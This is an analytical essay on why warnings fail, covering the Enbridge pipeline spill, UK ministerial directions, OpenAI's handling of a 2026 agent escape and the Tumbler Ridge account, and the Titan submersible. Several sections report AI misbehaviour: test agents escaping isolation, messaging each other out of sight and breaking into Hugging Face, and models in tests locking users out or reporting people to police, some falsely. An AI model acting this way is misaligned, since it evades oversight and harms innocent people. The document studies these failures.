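The regional manager said people would see or smell a burst, and he took the lack of reports as evidence against one: "We haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been calling the emergency number about the smell since Sunday evening, but the dispatchers had not told Enbridge. The Tyee reports that he knew why the company had adopted the ten-minute rule. If so, reminding him would probably not have changed his answer.

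Canada's National Energy Board, the regulator at the time, also found that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and had not followed approved procedures.

### Which rule might have interrupted the spill

Under the water company's rule, a large oil spill would score 3 for severity and 2 for reversibility. Sunday's leak alarm would have added a point, because it had disappeared from the screen without anyone finding out why it went off. The total of 6 would have kept the line shut on Monday until two senior people had read the evidence. If they had refused both restarts, about 683,000 fewer gallons would have escaped.

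Someone new to the data could have seen that something was wrong. On Monday morning, an operator on the next shift looked through the earlier data, noticed the large pressure drop at Marshall and told his shift lead at once. The company's rule would have required someone to look at those data before 04:00.

But the regional manager was willing to allow another start even after that operator spoke up. A second opinion might therefore have failed too, unless the rule also specified what evidence would rule out a leak. Enbridge could have required someone to inspect the line before a restart. The break was only 0.6 miles from the Marshall pumping station, and the company had a maintenance crew in town.

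Even the existing rule would have prevented most of the spill if staff had followed it. The first leak alarm on Monday appeared at 04:12. If they had stopped the pumps at 04:22 and kept the line shut, about 135,000 gallons would have gone into the line instead of 683,000, based on the average rate for the two restarts. That would have cut the whole spill by about 65 per cent. The reduction may have been larger, because the operator added pumps during the restarts.

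The people who wanted to keep pumping also decided whether the ten-minute rule applied. Software could have called someone outside the control room ten minutes after the first alarm, whether or not an analyst had explained it. Some of those calls would have been about harmless bubbles. That is acceptable on a line with few leak alarms, but on a line with several a day, operators would need a better alarm before using this rule.

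### Ministerial directions in the United Kingdom

The British government has a formal procedure for overruling a senior official. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The officer must object in writing if a minister's proposal fails any of four tests:

- **Regularity:** the law and the agreed budget allow the department to spend the money.
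- **Propriety:** the plan follows good practice and respects Parliament's control over spending.
- **Value for money:** the benefits justify what taxpayers will pay.
- **Feasibility:** the department can make the plan work on schedule.

The minister can still go ahead by giving a written order, called a ministerial direction. The department sends copies to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and can decide to investigate. The department also publishes the direction, though it may wait until its next annual accounts if immediate disclosure would do harm.

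Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, or about three a year. They issued a quarter of them from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic required fast spending on uncertain evidence, and none from 2011 to 2014. The sums range from tens of billions of pounds to £500 for travel that did not fit the Ministry of Defence's normal rules.

In April 2022, Matthew Rycroft, the senior official at the Home Office, objected to a plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which the government hoped would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats. Rycroft wrote that he lacked evidence of a deterrent effect large enough to make the plan value for money. Priti Patel, the Home Secretary, directed him to proceed. The department published both letters within days, so anyone could read what he had warned about and who had overruled him. The Supreme Court ruled the plan unlawful in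 2023. The next government cancelled it in 2024, saying that it had cost £700 million and that four people had gone to Rwanda, all of them volunteers. This does not show that Rycroft was right to doubt the deterrent effect, because the plan never operated as its designers intended.

The procedure depends on officials' willingness to use it. In 2016 the National Audit Office found several cases in which accounting officers had not asked for a direction despite serious doubts about value for money, including a failed reorganisation of fire service control rooms. Some officials feared that a request would look like a breakdown in their relationship with the minister. But former civil servants say that merely threatening to ask for a direction can lead ministers to consider other options. Nobody counts those cases, so the number of directions does not show how much influence the procedure has.

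### Adapting the procedure to an AI advisor

An AI advisor has no career or relationship with the minister to protect. It will object whenever its rules require it, so it might have objected in the cases that the National Audit Office criticised. But it also loses nothing by objecting too often. Ministers and journalists notice a direction partly because there are only about three a year. The pump software gives 200 warnings a year, and a manager who had to sign a formal order to override each one would soon sign them without reading them.

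A direction also moves responsibility for the decision from the official to the minister. An AI advisor has no such responsibility to transfer. The shift manager was responsible for pump 3 both before and after the warning, so a signed order would add only proof that the manager knew of the danger.

The company can restore some of the procedure's force by asking a person to adopt the objection. For the few overrides that score 6 or more, the duty engineer would read the evidence and either endorse the warning or explain why not. If the engineer endorses it, the pump stays off unless the operations director orders otherwise in writing. The engineer can then argue the case to the director, who has to answer it. The engineer's signature must mean that they agree with the warning, since one that only confirmed receipt would add nothing.

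Other parts of the procedure are easier to apply to an AI advisor. The official must object before the money is spent and name the test that the plan fails. An advisor could likewise state whether an action breaks the law, breaks a company rule, costs more than it is worth or cannot work. "Running pump 3 breaks the vibration limit in the maintenance manual" is easier to check than a general statement of risk.

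The automatic copy to the auditor is also worth adopting, because it means an overruled official does not have to decide whether to go over the minister's head. The software could send every written order to the company's internal auditors. A separate rule covers who outside the company should be told.

In Northern Ireland, a direction also needs the approval of the finance minister, or of the whole Executive if it may affect other departments. An organisation could copy this for overrides that would affect another department, which may see the risk very differently.

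### Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's August technical report, so it is the company's own account of who knew what.

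Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents exchanging messages during a security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that the agents had gained extensive control of it. The responders took the service offline and repaired it. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it and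 eight weeks after the team's observation in May.

At least two groups at OpenAI had therefore seen the agents exchanging messages before the July repairs, but the leaders of the response did not have that information when they needed it. With it, they might have kept the tests closed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it adds that this is clear with hindsight. It does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be unimportant, which would help readers judge how unreasonable the decision of 27 June was.

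*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June and decided to let the test continue, so that warning was not missed. They may have understood the danger and accepted it, or thought the agents' behaviour was harmless, but the published account does not give their reasons.

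Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times) that two employees e-mailed senior executives months before the incident. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The newspaper saw the e-mails and reports that the executives ignored them.

### The faster response in September

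In August, OpenAI made pausing the default response to a serious alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that alerts about likely violations of critical security limits now go to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The wider monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

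In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while training was still running, according to Business Today. The company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

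The September case is better evidence than OpenAI's claim about how its new monitoring would have performed in July. The company replayed the recorded activity and found that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour during the July tests, so the earlier alert is plausible. But we cannot tell from the replay how people would have responded, and when an alert reached people on 27 June, the test went on.

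OpenAI's 30-minute rule resembles Enbridge's ten-minute rule and has a similar weakness. A responder can stop the countdown by deciding that the alert is false, as Enbridge's analyst did. OpenAI could guard against this by requiring responders to record the evidence that ruled out the danger, and someone from another team to confirm it, before the activity continues.

In its August report, OpenAI also promises rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. The last rule matters because, in July, testing resumed two days after responders found the compromise. Whoever approves a restart should have to read every open warning about the system, including those sent to other teams.

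### Overruled, misread and undelivered warnings

All these warnings failed to stop the work in time, but for different reasons, so they need different remedies.

| What went wrong | Example | How it appears in the record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone understood the warning and overruled it. | Patel directed Rycroft to proceed with the Rwanda plan. | The person opened the warning and gave a reason that addresses the danger. | Send the objection to someone independent, and make the work wait if the harm would be serious. |
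| Someone misread the warning. | Enbridge's analysts took the leak alarms for column separation. | The reason conflicts with the evidence, or describes a different problem. | Show the evidence more clearly, and require proof that rules out the more dangerous explanation. |
| The warning never reached the person who needed it. | Enbridge's evening shift did not pass on the leak alarm. | There is no sign that the right person received it. | Name the recipient, require an acknowledgement, and try someone else if none arrives. |

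The remedy for one failure can be useless for another. Enbridge's staff received the leak alarm repeatedly on Monday morning and misread it each time, so repeating it more often would have achieved little. Requiring managers to get a second person's approval before overriding a warning would not have helped the incoming shift lead, who said he did not know there had been a warning. Clearer wording would not have changed Patel's mind, because she already knew what Rycroft's objection was.

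Some warnings fail in more than one way. The team at OpenAI that saw the agents' messages in May may not have realised how serious they were, and the leaders in July lacked the information. Even if a note had reached the leaders, it might have made the activity sound unimportant. The note would also have needed to state the danger, as an objection does.

The e-mails to OpenAI's executives are the hardest to classify because an executive who doesn't answer may have missed the message, misunderstood it or decided against it. The employees cannot tell whether to send it again, explain it better or take it to someone else. A company can remove that doubt by logging such warnings in the same system as the software's objections, with a deadline for a written answer. If no answer arrives by then, the system should forward the warning to the next person on the list, with a note that the first recipient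 did not reply.

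## Reporting an overruled warning outside the organisation

An escalation rule works only inside the organisation. If the operations director also orders the pump to keep running, the warning can go no further under the rule, even if the people in danger live across the road. Somebody then has to decide whether to tell them, the police or a regulator. OpenAI faced such a decision in 2025 over a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people.

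### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but nobody told the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

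OpenAI confirmed this outline in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the flagged account went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time. Its system for catching banned users missed a second account the attacker had opened, and OpenAI discovered it only after the police named her.

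Other details come from people who spoke anonymously to a newspaper. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some saw signs of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The company told the newspaper that it had considered alerting them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and many other articles repeat the Journal's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

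The automatic flag was a warning about a person, not an objection to a decision. The employees who wanted to call the police came closest to objecting.

### Who decided not to call the police

Accounts differ on who decided not to alert police. The Journal writes that OpenAI's leaders did, but does not name them. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the Journal but attributes the decision to the dozen employees themselves. O'Leary's letter uses only "we".

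The victims' lawyers allege that a safety team recommended a referral, that leaders vetoed it, and that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was in charge of the decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. In his quoted remarks, Kwon does not say who was involved. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, an unreliable summary that gets the month of the shooting wrong, reports that an OpenAI manager told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team make these judgements.

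The answer affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If the reviewers applied the company's test and concluded that the case did not meet it, the test may be flawed or they may have misread the messages. If leaders vetoed a specialist team's recommendation, the company should also ask who may overrule that team and on what grounds. An override record with a name and a reason would have shown which happened. The witnesses who sued in September are now trying to get the equivalent through the courts by seeking all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

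### "Imminent and credible risk"

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A threat might not meet this standard because the user is clearly writing a story, or because there is no sign that they will act soon.

Imminence is a sensible condition for an emergency call, but a poor one for a danger that develops slowly. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Even if the reviewers were right in June that Van Rootselaar was not about to attack anyone, that could have changed by the winter, by which time she was using the second account. The water company's escalation rule adds up repeated warnings, but OpenAI could not have added them up across the two accounts because it did not know that both belonged to the same person.

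O'Leary's letter describes several changes, some of which OpenAI began months earlier. The criteria now allow for users who may be dangerous even if they have not discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

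The wording of the test has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company now accepts less explicit evidence that a user poses such a risk. OpenAI says that software flags an account and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out that the changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

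It is still unclear how far the June messages fell short of the old criteria. The American magazine Mother Jones reported that messages from the first account discussed an attack on a famous real shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, the reviewers had evidence of a possible target. OpenAI's lawyers replied in a filing that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). These claims can both be true, in which case a referral in June would have warned the police about the shooter but identified the wrong location.

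### Why one shooting cannot set the threshold

To judge OpenAI's threshold for reporting, an investigator would also need the cases of users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Those cases don't get written about, and anyone who reads the June messages now knows what happened in February. This case alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI should report every such flag.

No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The Journal reports that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral about the ChatGPT messages might have persuaded them to keep the guns out of the home, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

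When very few users are dangerous, most of the people a company reports to the police can be harmless. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. The software flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. If the company reports every flag, the police receive reports on about 111 harmless people for each dangerous one.

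Now suppose that reviewers clear 95 per cent of the harmless people but mistakenly clear 30 of the 90 dangerous ones. The company then refers 560 people to the police, about one in nine of whom is dangerous. Any of the 30 could carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Unless the reviewers get better at telling the two groups apart, the company can catch more of the 30 only by referring more harmless people.

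Figures are scarce. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not say how many flags these referrals came from, how many referrals led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore calculate what share of the referrals concerned a real danger.

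OpenAI's child-safety reports give an idea of how many violent conversations it might refer. It sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. If it referred violent conversations at the same rate, it would send about 63,000 a quarter, over 300 times as many as it does now. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which reviewers can often recognise from the file itself. Deciding whether a violent message is a threat, a joke or a short story depends much more on interpretation.

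### What a referral can do to the user

Some referrals seem justified. In March 2026, a financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park and claimed to have bought guns. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer later said he had owned no guns. Because he had named a target, a means and a time, even a narrow test for referral would probably have covered him, so the case does not support lowering the threshold.

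A Brazilian case, which Rijo also describes, is harder to judge. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The police may have protected a child or detained a man for things he would never have done. Either way, a referral should include enough of the conversation for someone else to check how the company interpreted it.

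Every user loses some privacy, because the company has to monitor many conversations to find a few threats. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues against stricter monitoring. He expects that a rule requiring chatbot companies to report more of what people write would also reach e-mail, text messages and stored documents. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of users they report each year. He thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether its process was sound and whether staff followed it.

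### Lawsuits, inquiries and Bill C-34

By November 2026, families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia had filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police, but OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. On 18 November it asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 suits. The court has not ruled on that request. OpenAI also wants the case moved to British Columbia, and Corley scheduled a hearing on the move for 17 December.

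On 3 December, Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, an American law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy rules. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages. She allowed the parties to black out passages such as instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the unredacted complaints were due on the public record on 8 December, but that the parties still had to agree on what to remove from the complete logs.

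In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over its records of the shooter's conversations. In its lawsuit, the province is seeking money, an automatic cut-off for some violent ChatGPT conversations, and independent inspections of OpenAI's safety practices, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026).

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, but by late September it was not yet law. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output and to have procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. According to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026), companies would have to publish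 their safety plans, which a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee. The duties that the two articles describe do not include calling the police.

Critics worry that the bill will make companies too cautious. In *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*, Dehaas cites a study of comments that disappeared from selected political and news pages in Germany after a similar European law took effect. On Facebook, 99.7 per cent of those comments were legal. The study covered deleted comments, but a law on referrals could similarly lead companies to report harmless users if it fined companies for every threat they missed and never for a needless report.

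### Models that reported wrongdoing in tests

In the Tumbler Ridge case, software raised the flag and people decided how to respond. An AI advisor with e-mail access could contact the police or a regulator itself, and some models have tried to in tests.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model a command line, placed it in scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, and told it to do something like "take initiative". The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, it wrote to American regulators about falsified drug trials at a fictional company. Anthropic warned that an agent with these instructions could take such action mistakenly if its information was incomplete or misleading.

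*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported much more often when they were instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow. A company that adds a sentence about integrity to an advisor's instructions could therefore accidentally cause it to report misconduct to outsiders.

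Some models also tried to report companies that had done nothing wrong. When Anthropic released its testing tool Petri in October 2025, it described models that tried to expose companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were following the pattern of a whistleblower story more than weighing the harm.

A model made a similar mistake in a test with no staged crime. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging a daily fee of two dollars, the model tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

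All of these were simulations, and models may behave differently in real use. The newer models companies use today may also have better judgement. But the results show that a model can be willing to report before it can tell what deserves reporting.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that a model might in principle be right to expose severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, it asks Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation. The reasons it gives are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

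OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The 2025 edition bars a model from adopting enforcement of the law or morality as a goal of its own, and lists whistleblowing among the examples.

These rules apply to what the model does by itself. Anthropic's rule does not rule out reports that somebody has authorised, and neither rule prevents a company from using other software to flag conversations for its staff, as OpenAI does.

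### Arguments for and against letting the advisor report

The case for letting an advisor contact outsiders is strongest when its managers are causing the danger. Suppose the water company's directors know that a chemical has contaminated the supply and order everyone to keep quiet. An advisor that can object only to those directors cannot help the people drinking the water. A human engineer in the same position might call the regulator, and many countries protect employees who do so. An AI advisor might also notice the contamination first, and it has no salary or career to lose.

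But an advisor usually has less to go on than the engineer. It may see a laboratory result but not the e-mail explaining that somebody mislabelled the sample, and it cannot walk down the corridor to ask. If it reported the result, an innocent company could face an investigation, and its customers could stop trusting safe water, before anyone found the mistake. If a thousand companies use the same model, the same misunderstanding could produce a thousand false reports.

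Someone could also deceive the advisor on purpose. If a competitor knows that the advisor reports apparent fraud, planting a few forged invoices where it will read them may be enough to bring in the police. A human whistleblower can be fooled too, but investigators can ask them where the documents came from.

A doctor or lawyer who suspects that the advisor may send confidential files to outsiders will keep the most sensitive ones away from it. The advisor will then give worse advice and be less likely to detect the wrongdoing it was supposed to report.

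Machines already contact the authorities in simpler cases. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include eCall, which phones the emergency services when sensors detect a serious crash. Sensors can measure a crash fairly reliably, and eCall always calls the same number and sends a short, fixed set of data. A false call wastes some time, but nobody is accused of wrongdoing. A water company could reasonably let software alert the fire brigade to a chlorine leak in the same way. But deciding that a manager is covering up a leak requires judging people's motives, which the models in the tests got wrong.

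### Referral, ombudsman or inspectable record

An organisation can give an overruled warning some way out without letting the advisor choose whom to tell.

| Design | Who decides whether outsiders hear | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-approved referral | A named person in the organisation | Somebody checks the evidence and can answer questions about it. | Managers who caused the danger can refuse. |
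| Independent ombudsman | A person outside the chain of command, whom management cannot overrule | A captured management cannot bury the warning. | The ombudsman needs expert knowledge, access to confidential files and time to read them. |
| Record open to a regulator | The regulator, when it inspects | The organisation discloses little at first, and the regulator can examine refusals as well as referrals. | The inspection may come months after the harm. |

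OpenAI used the first design in June 2025. It works if the person who approves referrals is competent and independent of anyone the publicity would hurt. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's leaders put the company's reputation first. Kwon denies that the people involved failed to prioritise safety, but outsiders cannot check either claim.

An ombudsman would have given the employees who wanted to call the police somewhere else to take their concerns. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and other AI companies asked for a similar channel in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

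An ombudsman can also consider evidence too weak to justify a report to the police. The earlier threshold is the harm done by a false report divided by the harm prevented by a justified one. Suppose a justified report prevents 100 units of harm. If a false report to the police does 20 units of harm to an innocent person, the threshold is 20 per cent. If a confidential review by the ombudsman does only 2, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, provided that the ombudsman has time to read every case and passes on the serious ones.

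The third design would help in deciding where to set the threshold. An inspector could sample the cases that OpenAI referred and those it narrowly decided not to refer, then compare both with what the users did next. At present the company chooses what to disclose. It has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. A regulator would learn more from the safety plans in Bill C-34, although a plan describes how a company intends to handle warnings and may include little about what it did with a particular one. Bruno argues that the regulator also needs the power to inspect the evidence behind the plans.

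After the shooting, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review its earlier flags and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Both tasks would be easier if each serious case already had a record of the flag, the staff's recommendation, the decision, the reason for it and a date for reviewing the user again. The review date matters most for cases just below the threshold, because they would otherwise stay closed after failing an imminence test.

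Such a record needs strict privacy rules from the start. The shooter's full ChatGPT history contains more than 29,000 messages, and Corley's order shows that a company cannot rely on a court to keep conversations sealed. The regulator could read most entries with codes instead of names and request a conversation only when it needs one. The company should delete the entries for harmless users once the date for the second look has passed and any inspection is over.

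The water company could use all three designs. The duty engineer or a named lawyer may report a danger to the regulator. If both recommend a report on an override that scores 6 or more, and the operations director refuses, the software automatically sends the objection and the director's written reason to an outside ombudsman. The company agrees to this in advance and tells its staff, so the advisor is using a channel its owners approved. If the drinking water is contaminated and the ombudsman does not answer within an hour, a deputy takes the case. The regulator may inspect the whole file at any time, including the reports the director refused to make.

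## Reviewing the record and measuring whether overrides were right

A regulator's right to inspect the file doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads the file properly until after an accident. The hull monitor of the submersible Titan recorded signs of serious damage 11 months before the hull collapsed, but the company that ran the vessel looked at the data and kept diving.

### What the Titan's hull monitor recorded

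The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in its submersible Titan. They sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder of five layers, each roughly an inch thick and glued to the next. On 18 June 2023, the hull imploded during a descent and killed all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) describes how the monitor used eight acoustic sensors to pick up the sound of small cracks forming and pairs of strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed under pressure. The pilot saw a green, yellow or red indicator. Thirty acoustic "hits" in one dive turned it yellow, and 50 turned it red, which meant abandoning the dive. The count reset to zero for each dive.

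On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, people on board and the crew of a small boat above them heard a loud bang. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) matches the bang to the stored data. Acoustic activity began to rise at about 15:17. At 15:26:45, five acoustic sensors registered bursts of between 18,000 and 26,000 millivolts, and several strain gauges jumped at the same instant. The other three acoustic sensors registered almost nothing, although two of them sat between sensors that registered the bursts. Investigators concluded that all three had been out of order for the whole 2022 season.

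Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its metal frame. The director of engineering reviewed the data, saw that some strain readings had changed and told Rush. The director later testified that the shifted frame "seemed like a reasonable explanation" at the time, according to GeekWire. Staff looked over the outside of the vessel, but a coating hid most of the outer wall, and they did not remove the lining over the inner wall. Even a full view of both walls would not have revealed a gap between two layers. Rush told the director that they should dive again "and see what happens."

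Titan dived again four days later, and twice more that month. The monitor stored the evidence of damage on all three dives. Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so a plot of strain against depth should be nearly straight for a sound hull. Titan's was, up to and including dive 80. On dives 81, 82 and 83, the line from some gauges bent in the top 500 metres or so. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had separated, so that they responded independently to light pressure near the surface and much like an intact hull further down.

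OceanGate plotted strain against time, with depth as a separate curve. The strain curve also changes with how fast the submersible sinks and how long it stays on the bottom, so it is hard to compare two dives. The bend was in the company's files, but nobody there drew the graph that would have revealed it.

### Why nobody acted on the data

According to the NTSB, the acoustic signals on the dives after the bang never rose high enough to trigger an alert, so there was no warning to override. OceanGate had based its alert levels on earlier hulls and scale models, which it had built by a different method and which made different sounds as they failed. Rush alone decided on any changes to the levels, and no employee could explain to the U.S. Coast Guard how he had chosen them.

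Even the number of hits is uncertain, because OceanGate never clearly defined a hit. Its log for dive 83 lists 40 acoustic incidents per sensor, which seems more than enough for a yellow warning if they were hits, but they may have been something else. To compare one month with the next, a reviewer needs a written definition of what the system counts.

Both investigations found that OceanGate should have stopped using the hull after dive 80, but they give the misreading different weight. The NTSB names poor engineering as the probable cause and the flawed analysis as a contributing factor. The U.S. Coast Guard lists the failure to analyse the data among the primary causes. It also found that nobody on the expedition with authority over safety had the expertise to interpret the strain readings.

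An engineer looking at the data in July 2022 would have had a harder job than the investigators, who knew that the hull had failed. Titan reached the Titanic twice after the bang, so the first damage was not enough to destroy it. The hull then spent months outdoors in a Canadian winter and travelled about 2,900 nautical miles under tow, and either may have weakened it further. But plotting strain against depth is standard and doesn't require knowing the outcome, and a bend in the line after dive 81 would have been enough reason to keep people out of the vessel until someone had explained the bend.

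The reviewer would also have needed protection from Rush. In 2019, after an employee found a crack in Titan's first hull, an earlier director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition. OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards. His successors could conclude that they would risk their own jobs by refusing too.

A company whose equipment can kill people should make the next use depend on the review. After an unexplained jump in its readings, a submersible should stay out of service until a qualified person outside the operating team has examined the data and signed a conclusion. OceanGate instead used the next dive as the test.

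### Costing a year of overrides

Most reviews cover many small decisions rather than a single decision about a hull. Suppose an organisation's staff overrode 400 objections last year, and 20 of those decisions ended in harm. As in the earlier examples, heeding a warning means a loss of 1 unit and a harm means a loss of 30. The overrides led to a loss of 20 × 30 = 600 units. If heeding all 400 warnings had prevented every harm, staff would have lost only 400 units. A manager who stopped at this comparison might order staff to override less often.

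The order would be a mistake, because the total combines two very different groups.

| Reason given | Overrides | Harms | Share ending in harm | Cost of overriding | Cost of heeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Already handled" | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 60 | 250 |
| "No time" | 150 | 18 | 12% | 540 | 150 |
| All overrides | 400 | 20 | 5% | 600 | 400 |

People who wrote "already handled" were nearly always right, and making them heed the warnings would have cost 190 units more than it saved. People who wrote "no time" caused 18 of the 20 harms. If only the "no time" group had been made to heed its warnings, the total cost would have been 210 units, with 60 from the "already handled" group and 150 from the "no time" group. That is 390 less than the overrides actually cost and 190 less than heeding every warning would have cost.

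The split also makes the conclusion firmer. Overriding all 400 warnings becomes the worse choice at about 13 harms, and a year with 20 could be an unlucky one in which the normal number is 12 or 13. There is less doubt within the groups. The "already handled" group had two harms, where overriding becomes the worse choice above eight, and the "no time" group had 18, where it becomes the worse choice above five.

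Someone short of time may lose more than 1 unit by heeding a warning, because the work they put off may be urgent too. But the 150 rushed overrides led to a loss of 540 units, an average of 3.6 each, so heeding those warnings would have been better if the average loss from doing so was smaller than that.

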